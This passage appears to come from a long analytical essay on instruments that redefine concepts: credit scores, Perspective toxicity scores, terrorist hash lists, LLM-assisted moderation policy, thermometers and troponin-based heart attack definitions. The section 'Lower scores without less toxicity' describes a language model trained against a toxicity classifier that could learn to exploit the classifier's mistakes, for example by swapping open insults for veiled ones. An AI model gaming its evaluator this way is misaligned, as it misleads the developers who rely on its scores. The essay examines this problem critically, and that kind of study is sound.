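A lender can instead assume that rejected applicants are riskier by some factor, such as two, but it has to choose the factor. It could also look up how they repaid loans from other lenders. Those are real outcomes, but they exist only for people whom another lender approved, possibly on different terms. The worst option is to count every rejected applicant as a default. In the example, the score's accuracy would then be 97% regardless of what those people would have done, which makes the evaluation completely circular.

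The most reliable method is to lend to a random sample of rejected applicants. If the lender gave loans to 40 of the 400 and 24 defaulted, it could estimate that 60% of the group would default, give or take about 15 percentage points. The losses on those 24 loans may be affordable for small credit card limits, but few lenders would want to try this with mortgages.

Many lenders now use machine learning, which can draw on more data, such as bank transactions, and can find combinations of factors that a scorecard misses. A better model may rank existing borrowers more accurately, but it doesn't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Its predictions for unfamiliar applicants also depend on its own assumptions. A scorecard adds up points the same way for everyone, while a model built from decision trees treats people outside the range of its training data much like the nearest borrowers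 in that data. Either method could be wrong. Avery and colleagues reported a similar concern about the scorecards of the 1990s, which might predict poorly for groups that were scarce in the data used to build them. New kinds of data can help indirectly if they lead a lender to approve people it used to reject, because the lender can then see whether those people repay.

### Default as an outcome anchor

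Once a lender has made a loan, it can still check the credit score against whether the borrower repays, which doesn't depend on a labeller's judgement. This is how researchers could discover that loans to borrowers with scores just above 620 performed worse than the scores implied. Many other uses of classifiers lack such a check. In content moderation, for example, no later event shows whether a comment was toxic.

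But the score can influence the outcome through the price of the loan. The FTC, America's consumer protection agency, says lenders use scores to set what borrowers pay as well as to decide who qualifies. Poon sees this use of scores in pricing as the main change they brought to mortgages. Under the old rules, a lender mostly accepted or rejected people, but a numerical scale let it offer riskier borrowers loans on different terms.

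On a 30-year mortgage of $200,000, raising the interest rate from 6% to 9% increases the monthly payment from about $1,200 to $1,610. Suppose that 10 of 100 borrowers with low scores would default at the lower rate and 14 at the higher one. In this example of performative prediction, the lender sees 14 defaults and may conclude that the group deserved the higher rate, although the rate caused four of them. To measure the rate's effect on defaults, the lender would have to charge similar borrowers different rates, preferably at random.

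Scores can also prevent defaults. Avery and colleagues mention that lenders can use them to direct collection staff towards the borrowers most likely to fall behind. If an early phone call leads to a workable repayment plan, a borrower with a low score may look safer than the score predicted. The higher price pushes the default rate up and the phone call pushes it down, so a score could appear well calibrated while affecting many of the outcomes.

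Lenders also decide what counts as default, even though the missed payments themselves are facts. Avery and colleagues note that a "bad" account might be any account with a payment 30 days late in the past year, or only an account with more serious trouble. Suppose that, of 1,000 borrowers, 80 are at some point 30 days late, 30 are 90 days late and 12 lose their homes. The default rate could be 8%, 3% or 1.2%, depending on the definition, and the score that best predicts a late payment may not be the one that best predicts a lost home. In their own analysis, Avery and colleagues count a loan as defaulted if the lender renegotiates it and forgives some of the overdue debt, but they warn that lenders don't all record such cases consistently.

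### A second score for American mortgages

FICO long dominated credit scoring for American mortgages, but in September 2026 the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, let all lenders that sell loans to them use a rival score, VantageScore 4.0 (Liezel Once, 2026, *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately*). That month, 37% of applications in Fannie Mae's underwriting system included a VantageScore 4.0 score (Bolivar, 2026, *Pulte targets FICO 'monopolies' while lenders shift to VantageScore*). Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac now also use the same pricing for loans with VantageScore 4.0 and loans with the classic FICO score (Sinnock, 2026, *GSEs, Rocket give lenders new reasons to adopt VantageScore*). The agency aims to fully introduce a newer FICO score, 10T, in September 2028 (Once, 2026, *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout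 of FICO 10T*).

Having two scores makes it harder to mistake either one for creditworthiness itself. Someone who scores 650 on one and 670 on the other meets a cutoff of 660 only if the lender uses the second. But the scores are not independent checks on each other, because both rely on credit bureau records, and the mortgages available for testing them went largely to borrowers whom lenders approved with the help of a FICO score. If both scores are wrong about the same rejected applicant, their agreement will look like evidence that they are right.

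### When a score counts as a decision

EU data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that its customers made the decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the National Law Review, the ruling left a Wiesbaden court to determine whether German law contained a valid exception.

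The test in the ruling is how much a score influences decisions in practice, so a lender may not count as the decision-maker just because it has the formal power to overrule the score. By that test, AIM-NASH makes many of the decisions that liver pathologists sign off on.

In a later case, a mobile phone company refused an Austrian a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court ruled that people in this position are entitled to an explanation that lets them understand and challenge the decision (CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025)). The scoring company doesn't have to publish its algorithm. If it claims that the information is a trade secret, a regulator or court must weigh both sides' interests (CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*).

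This kind of explanation can help someone who has been confused with another person or whose file lists a debt they have already paid. It is less helpful to someone whose file is accurate but whose score is still misleading. Their best evidence against the score would be a record of paying the company's bills on time, but they can't build that record because the company has refused them a contract.

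## Has toxic speech come to mean what a classifier scores as toxic?

A judgment that a comment is toxic can't be checked against a later outcome, as a prediction about a loan can be checked against repayment. For most of the past decade, many websites and researchers have relied on Perspective API, a free service launched in 2017 by Jigsaw, a unit of Google. It gives a piece of text a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. It closes on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

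### How ratings became a score

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the project to a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women whom the Gamergate harassment campaign had tried to silence.

The definition refers to something observable, whether people leave a discussion. But Jigsaw trained Perspective on people's opinions of comments, not on records of who left. At least ten crowdworkers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the conversation it came from. Jigsaw combined their ratings into one label and trained neural networks to predict that label from the comment's text. The score is supposed to be the chance that a reader would find the comment toxic, so a comment that scores 0.9 isn't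 necessarily nastier than one that scores 0.6.

*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that the raters worked from a looser definition of toxicity than Perspective's public one. Their instructions counted a comment as toxic if it was rude or if it was likely to make someone leave the discussion, while the public definition requires both. For example, swearing about the referee on a football forum may be rude without driving anyone away, so it would be toxic under the instructions but not under the public definition.

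The link between toxicity and leaving is doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. This suggests that the same comment can repel one reader and hold another's attention, in which case no single score can be right for both. Toxic posts may still drive away the people they attack, because an average over all users could hide those departures.

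The scores are also easy to misread as probabilities. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw adjusted them to a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose 70% of the comments that score 0.7 in that dataset are toxic. On a forum where 5% of all comments are toxic, about 11% of the comments with that score would be toxic, assuming the classifier otherwise behaves the same way.

### What a threshold decides

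Publishers mostly used the scores to direct people's attention. The New York Times gave Jigsaw 16 million comments that its moderators had reviewed, and together they developed a tool for moderating comments in batches by score. The Spanish newspaper El País used Perspective to warn people about their comments before they posted them. Discourse, which makes forum software, let administrators choose which scores triggered a warning or a flag. Jigsaw advised against fully automatic moderation.

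A moderator in such a system could still overrule the score, so Perspective defined toxicity only in the weaker sense. But a threshold affected which comments people examined closely, much as the 620 line did for mortgage applications. Some partners also sent labelled comments back to Jigsaw. If their moderators had seen the scores, later versions of Perspective may have learned partly from earlier ones. Rieder and Skop found that Jigsaw had stopped publishing details of updates to its training data, so outsiders can't tell whether this happened.

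A separate score, also based on the Times's comments, estimated how likely the newspaper's moderators were to reject a comment. Other news sites adopted it, so the Times's moderation standards influenced what people could post on those sites.

Researchers relied on the scores more heavily. Hartmann and colleagues identified 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, of which 18 were critiques.

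| How the other papers used Perspective | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| As a detector to test or compare with others | 83 |
| To evaluate language models | 61 |
| To measure toxicity in online discussions | 50 |
| To filter the text used to train language models | 29 |

The 140 papers in the last three rows used Perspective to measure toxicity. In many of them, researchers needed a yes-or-no label for each text, so they picked a threshold such as 0.5 or 0.7, often without reporting it. If a benchmark counts a text as toxic when its score is above 0.5, the classifier defines toxicity in the stronger sense, whatever readers think of the text.

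Researchers had sensible reasons to use Perspective. It was free and fast, it did better than academic alternatives in realistic tests, and sharing a tool made their studies look comparable. *Why So Toxic?* (2022), a study of chatbots, measured Perspective's F1 as 0.58 against the majority opinion of three of the study's own researchers. It called Perspective the de facto standard in several fields and judged it accurate enough for the study's purposes.

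Tests that found higher agreement could be less informative than they looked. Hartmann and colleagues note that the toxicity labels in benchmarks usually came from the annotation scheme behind Perspective's own training data. Agreement with those labels shows that Perspective learned the scheme, but not that the scheme captures toxicity. When Perspective was tested against labels for political incivility in tweets by members of Congress, its F1 score stayed at or below 0.33 at every threshold. Perspective wasn't built to detect incivility, so the low score is mainly a problem for studies that used it for that purpose.

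Anyone who relied on Jigsaw's classifier, Perspective, also relied on its mistakes. In Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Another study found that an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97, and *Toxic Bias* found that Perspective rated German text as more toxic than text in other languages. Jigsaw didn't document who its raters were, so outsiders could measure these differences but couldn't tell whether the raters, the instructions or the choice of comments caused them.

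Jigsaw itself reported the problem with identity terms and ran a public competition to fix it. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that this openness makes Perspective's failures unusually easy to document, and that its closed competitors may be worse. Their evidence that dependence on Perspective reinforced itself is mostly qualitative.

### The same texts with new scores

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, often without telling its users. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues measured the effects by running old texts through it again (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). They started with RealToxicityPrompts, a standard dataset of about 100,000 sentences from the web, each split into a prompt for a language model to continue and the rest of the original sentence.

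| | Published scores (2020) | New scores (February 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Non-toxic prompts | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| Whole sentences scoring 0.75 or more | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

The number of prompts classified as toxic fell by nearly half, although the dataset's text had not changed. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 moved the other way.

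Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the outputs of 37 language models in HELM, a widely used benchmark that was then about six months old. The share of outputs counted as toxic changed for 13 models, and because many models had similar scores, 24 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd on the same outputs. The least toxic models hardly moved in the ranking.

Jigsaw's update also changed the scores of methods for making models less toxic. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the original outputs of one method published months earlier, the average score of the worst of 25 outputs fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. A researcher who compared a new method's 2023 scores with the older published figure could have reported an improvement of almost ten points that was entirely due to the update.

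The new scores may well have been better. Slurs and coded language change, and Jigsaw had been trying to reduce false alarms about identity terms. When pathologists stopped calling certain thyroid tumours cancer, they published their reasons and the patients' outcomes. Perspective's users, by contrast, got no version numbers, and Jigsaw's announcement group didn't cover every update. Finding out whether the classifier had improved or just become more lenient would require people to rate the prompts that switched category.

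After December, nobody will be able to rescore text with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets. They collected the scores between May and August 2026, so researchers can't use them to reconstruct the versions of Perspective that most earlier papers used.

### Lower scores without less toxicity

Developers have used toxicity scores both to make language models less toxic and to check whether they succeeded. Suppose a model writes 1,000 texts, and readers find 100 of them toxic. A classifier flags 80 of those, misses the other 20, which are veiled insults, and wrongly flags 40 harmless texts that mention gay people. The developers then train the model to get lower scores.

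| | Before training | The model stops mentioning gay people | It also replaces open insults with veiled ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts that readers find toxic | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Toxic texts the scorer flags | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Harmless texts the scorer flags | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Toxicity rate the developers report | 12% | 8% | 0% |

The developers don't have to intend any of this. Training rewards whatever lowers the toxicity score, including changes that exploit the scorer's mistakes, and a test with the same scorer can't detect those mistakes.

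Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, checked how far this happens by asking people. They trained versions of a language model on web text after removing documents with high Perspective scores. The strictest filter kept 22% of the documents. They filtered with Perspective because it most closely matched the target of the automatic evaluation. They also tried steering the model away from toxic text during generation and filtering its outputs with another classifier. With all three methods combined, the chance of at least one toxic output in 25 attempts from a harmless prompt fell from 44% to 1%, as scored by Perspective.

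At least three people then rated each of 300 outputs per version. Their average toxicity ratings also fell for the treated models, roughly in line with the scores. So the methods worked, and the worst case in the table didn't occur. This is a good reason not to dismiss every result that relies on Perspective for both training and testing.

However, after strong treatment, raters judged most of the outputs that still scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. This would happen if treatment removes real toxicity faster than it removes false alarms. In the example above, if training eliminated 76 of the 80 correctly flagged texts and none of the 40 false alarms, 40 of the remaining 44 flagged texts would be harmless. Any further drop in the score would come mostly from suppressing harmless text. In the strictest version of Welbl and colleagues' model, 30% of the outputs scoring above 0.5 contained the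 word "gay".

Filtering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, a harm the toxicity score couldn't measure. The decline was greater for text about women than about men, and for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in a dialect closer to that of white Americans. When Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts, Perspective rated the strictest model's responses to African-American English as more toxic, but human raters saw no clear difference.

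A later study, *Whispering Experts* (2024), added human ratings for the same reason. Its own toxicity scores closely tracked Perspective's, and Perspective raises many false alarms. Its raters judged which of two texts contained more "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language", which is Jigsaw's wording. Welbl and colleagues also adapted Jigsaw's instructions for raters. Because these ratings are independent of Perspective's scores, they can show that the classifier misapplies Jigsaw's concept of toxicity. But they rely on the same concept, so they can't show whether another would be better. None of these studies tested whether years of scores and warnings have changed what ordinary readers find toxic.

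### When being on the list is the definition

Platforms handle terrorist material partly by matching it against lists. When a company finds a terrorist video, it can compute a hash, a digital fingerprint that lets other companies recognise copies without sharing the video. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit whose members include YouTube and Meta, runs a shared database of these hashes. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) counts about 2.4 million hashes, covering some 408,000 distinct images, videos and documents.

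If a platform removed every match without reviewing it, "terrorist content" would in practice mean "on the list". GIFCT says that a match triggers no automatic removal and that each member makes its own decision. But members can't reconstruct an item from its hash, so they can check an entry only if they have a copy of the item. A member that finds a match also knows that somebody has listed the item, which makes its judgement an assisted label. By the end of 2025, members had given feedback on about 2% of the hashes. Nearly all of that feedback was in agreement, but it provides little evidence about the other 98%.

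At first, GIFCT's database covered only images and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list for al-Qaeda and ISIS, so anyone who used matches to measure terrorist content online would have found almost nothing from white supremacists, however much of it there was. Outside groups told GIFCT that this narrow scope reflected a wider bias towards Islamist extremism. GIFCT began adding material from live-streamed attacks in 2019 and later added manifestos and branded propaganda. It now also labels material by behaviour, and about three-quarters of those labels are for glorifying terrorist acts. This category depends heavily on context, because people can post the same clip to celebrate an attack or to document it.

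An image can stay on one of Meta's removal lists even after people disagree with the listing. In 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of police officers beating someone. A reviewer later added the image to a list for criminal organisations by mistake, and Meta's software began removing copies. *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, reports that 215 users appealed and Meta's reviewers sided with 210 of them. The cartoon still stayed on the list, so the software could keep removing copies.

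Those appeals were a good check on the list, but nobody used the results to correct it. Meta's systems alerted its engineers to the successful appeals, but a month later the company still hadn't reviewed the entry. It removed the image from the list only after the Oversight Board took up the case. The Board also found that Meta didn't measure how accurate its lists were for each policy. Meta has since described early tests of a tool that uses appeals to find wrongly listed material.

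### Writing rules with a model

Companies also use language models to help write the rules. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a method in which experts write a policy and label a small set of examples. GPT-4 then reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 to explain its reasoning, then look for ambiguities in the policy and clarify them. They repeat this until they are satisfied with the policy.

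The case for this method is strong. Suppose a policy bans instructions for making weapons, and GPT-4 applies it to a post about sharpening kitchen knives. The experts never meant to ban that, so they add an exception for household tools. New human moderators might have made the same mistake, and the exception also makes it clearer to users what the platform allows. OpenAI says the method cuts the time it takes to change a policy from months to hours, makes labels more consistent and exposes fewer people to disturbing material. Consistency is a problem in this field. Welbl and colleagues' raters had an agreement of only 0.49 on a measure similar to kappa, so whether a comment stays up can depend on who reviews it.

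The danger is that experts may change the rule to suit the model. Suppose a policy bans comments that demean an ethnic group, and GPT-4 keeps approving sarcastic jokes that the experts consider demeaning. After several failed rewrites, they settle for a ban on slurs and explicit insults, and GPT-4's agreement with them rises to 100%. The rule is clearer, but the platform no longer bans some of what it set out to ban. That may be a reasonable trade-off for a rule that everyone can apply, but the platform should make it deliberately, and the agreement figure doesn't show that there was a choice to make.

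OpenAI's procedure offers some protection because the experts label the examples first and GPT-4 doesn't see their labels. The first round is therefore a fair test of whether GPT-4 reads the policy as its authors do. In later rounds, the experts have adjusted the policy's wording to fit those examples, so they would need new examples to find out whether the policy works more generally.

More recent tools let each platform supply its own definition. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, available through Ollama since October 2025 (Ollama, *OpenAI gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025), classifies text by whatever policy a developer gives it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports that OpenAI first built the approach for internal use, and that a team can change its policy without retraining the model. Anyone can download the model and keep a fixed copy, which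 prevents the unannounced updates that troubled Perspective's users. But two platforms that both report "5% toxic" may mean quite different things. Hartmann and colleagues also warn that, with similar models, people track changes to the written policies no more carefully than they tracked changes to models.

OpenAI's hosted moderation service is closer to the older arrangement. It has 13 fixed categories, and Hartmann and colleagues note that the model behind it can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI says it builds the training data in a continuous loop that combines real-world content, expert labels and synthetic examples with active learning, in which the current model helps choose which cases people label next. The experts may judge those cases independently, but they may rarely see the kinds of harmful content that the model confidently classifies as harmless.

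OpenAI has also published teen safety policies on subjects such as dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals, written as prompts that developers can give directly to gpt-oss-safeguard. If many platforms adopt these prompts unchanged, one company's wording could again become the common definition. Unlike Perspective's users, though, those platforms could read the definition their classifier applies and rewrite it if they disagreed.

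## When is it legitimate for an instrument to define a concept?

Scientists began trusting thermometers over people's sense of hot and cold centuries ago, and few people regret it. Anyone who thinks the clinic was wrong to let its scan reader define disease has to explain why scientists were right to let thermometers define temperature. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the philosopher Hasok Chang, traces how they did it and makes a strong case that using an instrument to redefine a concept can improve the concept.

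Nobody could check the first thermometers against known temperatures, because nobody had measured any yet. People trusted the instruments because the liquid mostly rose when things felt hotter. But the instruments then gave them reason to doubt their sensations. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in a bowl of lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermometer gives the same reading on both sides of the bowl. People trusted the thermometer over their sensations, although they had first trusted it only because it agreed with what they felt.

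A temperature scale needs fixed points, and *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo) summarises how much work it took to establish them. In 1776, even the best thermometers gave readings for the boiling point of water that differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, which then reached 112.2°C before boiling explosively. Investigators eventually found that steam at standard pressure was a steadier reference than boiling water.

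Thermometers that agree at both fixed points can still disagree in between. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, gives readings for three liquids.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Choosing between them leads to what Chang calls the problem of nomic measurement. A thermometer maker observes the height of the liquid, h, and needs a rule, T = f(h), to work out the temperature, T. To test a proposed rule, the maker would have to observe h at several known values of T. But finding those values requires a thermometer, which already assumes such a rule.

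The nineteenth-century French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault made progress on this problem without solving it. He compared thermometers of the same type while varying details that shouldn't matter. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers containing air of different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other. If an object has only one temperature at a time, the mercury thermometers couldn't all be right. The air thermometers could still have shared an error, but one thermometer's reading couldn't have influenced another's. Their agreement was therefore better evidence than agreement between pathologists who have all accepted AIM-NASH's score.

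Others compared different kinds of instruments. Claude Pouillet estimated the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which uses the voltage between two metals. The results all came out near −40°C. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature using the theory of heat engines, so the definition no longer depended on any particular liquid or gas.

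### Epistemic iteration

Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Investigators have to start with a standard they know to be imperfect. They build an instrument that agrees with the standard in most cases but is more consistent or more sensitive. They then use the instrument to find and correct cases where the old standard contradicts itself. The corrected standard is the starting point for the next instrument. The foundation is never certain, but the process is justified because the measurements become more consistent and more precise, and work in a wider range of conditions.

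The clinic's second year could be the start of such a process. The doctors made their diagnoses first, the reader mostly agreed with them, and the doctors then reconsidered six scans. This was progress only if something improved besides agreement with the reader. Regnault's and Pouillet's tests could have failed, since the air thermometers might have diverged as badly as the mercury ones and Pouillet's methods might have given three different answers. The clinic's agreement in the third year was not a test of this kind, because it was bound to be 100%.

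### Operationalism

Percy Bridgman, an American physicist, had a more drastic answer to this circularity. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), he wrote that a concept is synonymous with the set of operations used to measure it. Chang's *Operationalism* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that Bridgman's experiments helped lead him to this view. He produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before. All existing gauges failed, so he had to decide what "pressure" would mean at those levels.

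Philosophers have mostly rejected the doctrine that the method of measurement defines the concept. If it did, the method would automatically be valid, and it would be pointless to ask whether it works. Carl Hempel objected that science would end up with a separate concept of length or temperature for every way of measuring it. People also mean more by a word than any one procedure covers. Bridgman later admitted that his statement of the doctrine went too far when read on its own.

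People can use what they already know to find a measure wrong, without relying on a rival instrument. In the eighteenth century, the potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted to know how hot his kilns were, at temperatures where mercury vaporised and glass melted. He noticed that clay shrinks in great heat and based a scale on the amount of shrinkage. When he converted it to Fahrenheit, one of his furnaces came out at 21,877°F. The chemist John Frederic Daniell later built his own high-temperature instrument, but one of his arguments against Wedgwood's figures didn't need it. Anyone who worked with silver knew that it melts soon after it glows bright red. By Wedgwood's figures, silver melted at four and a half times the temperature of red heat, which Daniell found impossible to believe.

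Even a strict follower of Bridgman should object to the clinic's third-year rule. Bridgman thought that two methods of measurement define two concepts, which strictly speaking should have different names. He allowed them to share a name if their results agreed wherever both methods applied. The doctors and the reader disagreed on ten of 100 scans, so the clinic should have called its new category something like "reader-positive" instead of "disease". The lung cancer researchers similarly gave their TROP2 marker its own name.

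### Symptoms and criteria

The definition of a concept often changes less openly than this. Ludwig Wittgenstein described how this happens in the *Blue Book*, notes he dictated to students in the 1930s. His example was angina, here meaning a throat infection. Suppose doctors define angina as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus. Finding the bacillus is then a criterion of angina, because it establishes the diagnosis by definition. An inflamed throat is only a symptom, which doctors have learned from experience accompanies the disease.

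A test result can start as a symptom of an illness and become a criterion for it. While doctors recognised the illness by a sore throat, finding the same bacillus in most patients would have been a discovery. Once the bacillus is part of the definition, a patient with a sore throat and no bacillus has some other illness. Wittgenstein thought that people often couldn't say which signs were their criteria, because they had never had to decide.

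One way to find out is to see what people do when the instrument conflicts with other evidence. In its third year, the clinic could no longer dismiss a high score in a patient who seemed otherwise healthy, though it could have in its first year.

### Construct validity

Psychologists have no agreed standard for testing a questionnaire that measures a trait such as anxiety. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed testing such measures through a network of predictions. A theory of anxiety might predict that scores rise before an exam, fall after successful treatment and correlate only weakly with vocabulary size. If the predictions come true, both the theory and the questionnaire gain support. If a prediction fails, either could be at fault, and researchers may have to revise both.

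Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, including whether a measure covers the whole construct, whether it also picks up something else, and what happens when people use it. They also ask whether the measure is reliable. A New York teacher with 26 years of experience scored 6 out of 100 on a statistical measure of effectiveness one year and 96 the next. A school district could define "effectiveness" as this score, but the score would have little to do with what people want to know about teachers, since few teachers go from terrible to excellent in a year.

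Researchers also compare a new measure with established ones. Jacobs and Wallach quote the observation that people distrust a new measure if its results differ from the old one's, and probably don't need it if the results are identical. A useful instrument therefore has to disagree with the old standard somewhere, and its developers have to justify those disagreements. At the clinic, that would mean following up the patients in the ten disputed scans.

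### Troponin and the redefinition of heart attack

In 2000, with no AI involved, cardiologists made a blood test central to the definition of heart attack. The test measures troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Under older World Health Organization criteria, doctors generally looked for two of three things: typical symptoms, changes on an electrocardiogram (ECG) and a rise in certain enzymes.

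*Myocardial infarction redefined* (Antman, Bassand and colleagues, 2000) instead required a typical rise and fall in troponin or an older marker, CK-MB, plus at least one other sign, such as symptoms of poor blood supply to the heart, ECG changes or a procedure on the coronary arteries. Direct evidence from the heart tissue was enough without a blood test. In Wittgenstein's terms, a raised marker moved part of the way from symptom to criterion, because it became necessary for most diagnoses of a recent heart attack in living patients but was not sufficient.

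The new definition added people whose heart damage was too slight for the older tests to detect. Doctors would previously have diagnosed many of them with unstable angina, in which the heart is short of blood but its muscle hasn't died. There was good evidence that troponin identified people in danger. A 1996 study led by Elliott Antman followed 1,404 patients with either unstable angina or a less extensive type of heart attack. Within 42 days, 3.7% of those with raised troponin died, compared with 1.0% of the others. Those deaths are an outcome anchor that doesn't depend on the definition of a heart attack.

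The change had a large effect on statistics. *Can we monitor heart attack in the troponin era* (Sanfilippo, Hobbs and colleagues, 2011) estimated how many non-fatal heart attacks occurred among people aged 35 to 79 in Perth, Australia. It applied criteria designed for population research, once with troponin results and once without, and compared both counts with hospital records.

| How heart attacks are counted | 1998 | 2003 | Change in rate, adjusted for age and sex |
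|---|---|---|---|
| Research criteria without troponin | 913 | 853 | −18% |
| Research criteria with troponin | 1,324 | 1,768 | +17% |
| Diagnoses in hospital records | 1,420 | 1,579 | −3.5% |

Heart attacks became either rarer or more common in the same city over the same five years, depending on the definition. This was partly because tests became more sensitive and laboratories lowered their thresholds. But in 2003, a quarter of the cases that met the criteria that included troponin had another diagnosis in the hospital records, most often unstable angina. Sanfilippo and colleagues think doctors may have been reluctant to diagnose a heart attack from a small rise in troponin.

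In *High-sensitivity troponin in the evaluation of patients with suspected acute coronary syndrome*, Shah, Anand and colleagues (2018) tested whether an even more sensitive test would help patients. Ten Scottish hospitals ran the existing test and the new one on blood from 48,282 people. At first, doctors saw only the existing test's results. The hospitals then switched to showing them only the new test's results, and were randomly assigned to switch early or late.

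The new test identified 1,771 patients whom the existing one had missed, and 83% of them were women. While doctors couldn't see the new results, 15% of such patients had a heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease within a year. Once doctors could see the results, 12% did, but this difference disappeared after adjustment for hospital, timing and patient characteristics. The estimate was imprecise, so a moderate benefit or harm is still possible.

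The new test did find people at considerable risk, but telling their doctors made no clear difference to their outcomes. One reason may be that only about a third of them had a type 1 heart attack, which starts with a problem in a coronary artery and is what standard treatment mainly targets. Shah and colleagues questioned the threshold, the 99th percentile, which only 1% of a healthy reference group exceeds. It shows how unusual a result is among healthy people, not who would benefit from treatment.

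*Top Things to Know* (Nedungadi, 2026) reports that the fifth version of the definition, published in August 2026, still uses the threshold, the 99th percentile for the patient's sex, to define injury to the heart muscle, a broader category than heart attack. According to the European Society of Cardiology (2026), the new version also replaces the numbered types of heart attack with primary, secondary and procedure-related ones because doctors found the numbers hard to apply. *High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin and the Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction* found that experts reviewing the Scottish patients agreed well on type 1 heart attacks (a kappa of 0.78) but less well on type 2 (0.49), in which another illness leaves the heart short of oxygen.

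### Who should count as ill?

Many instruments besides the troponin test have changed how a disease is defined. Bjørn Hofmann, a philosopher of medicine, argued in *The technological invention of disease* (2001) that technology shapes the concept of disease itself. It supplies the entities that doctors use to define diseases, such as proteins and genes. It affects which signs they look for and how they classify patients. It also determines what they can do, and people are readier to call something a disease if doctors can detect and treat it. If Hofmann is right, AI can't corrupt a concept of disease untouched by instruments, because there never was one. But that doesn't mean every change an instrument brings is an improvement.

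Rohlfsen and Parsons (2025), in *The poverty of diagnostic essentialism*, expect AI to push medicine further in this direction. They criticise the assumption that each disease has a fixed essence for doctors to discover. Under the alternative, which they call nominalism, diagnoses are groupings that come from patterns in data and can change as the data change. This fits heart attack quite well, since cardiologists have redefined it several times. But software can divide almost any set of patients into groups, including groups that make no difference to treatment or prognosis, so a nominalist still needs some reason to prefer one grouping to another.

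The overdiagnosis objection concerns the people a wider definition adds. Overdiagnosis means correctly finding a condition that would never have harmed the patient. In *The Impact of Definitions of Disease on Overdiagnosis*, Tikkinen, Halme and colleagues (2025) accept that expanding a disease's criteria can bring appropriate care to people who lacked it. But they warn that it often risks overtreatment and low-value care, which could eventually make health systems unaffordable.

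Both concerns apply to women with raised troponin. Healthy women have lower levels than healthy men, so a single threshold misses more women. In the Scottish trial, the sensitive test and separate thresholds raised diagnoses of type 1 heart attack by 25% in women and 6% in men, according to *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome*. Kristen Newby, who co-chaired the 2026 definition, says separate thresholds prevent systematic underdiagnosis in women (American College of Cardiology, *Global CV Societies Release Updated Universal Definition of MI*, 2026). That is a good reason to measure women against other women, but the Scottish trial gives little sign that the extra diagnoses help them.

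### Looping effects

Chang's history may be a poor guide to categories that people know they belong to. In *The looping effects of human kinds* (1995), the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that when experts classify people, those people may come to see themselves differently and change their behaviour, and the experts then have to revise the classification. One of his main examples was multiple personality. Early patients in the American wave of diagnoses that began in the 1970s typically had two or three personalities, but within about a decade the average was 17, as patients and therapists learned what the condition was supposed to look like.

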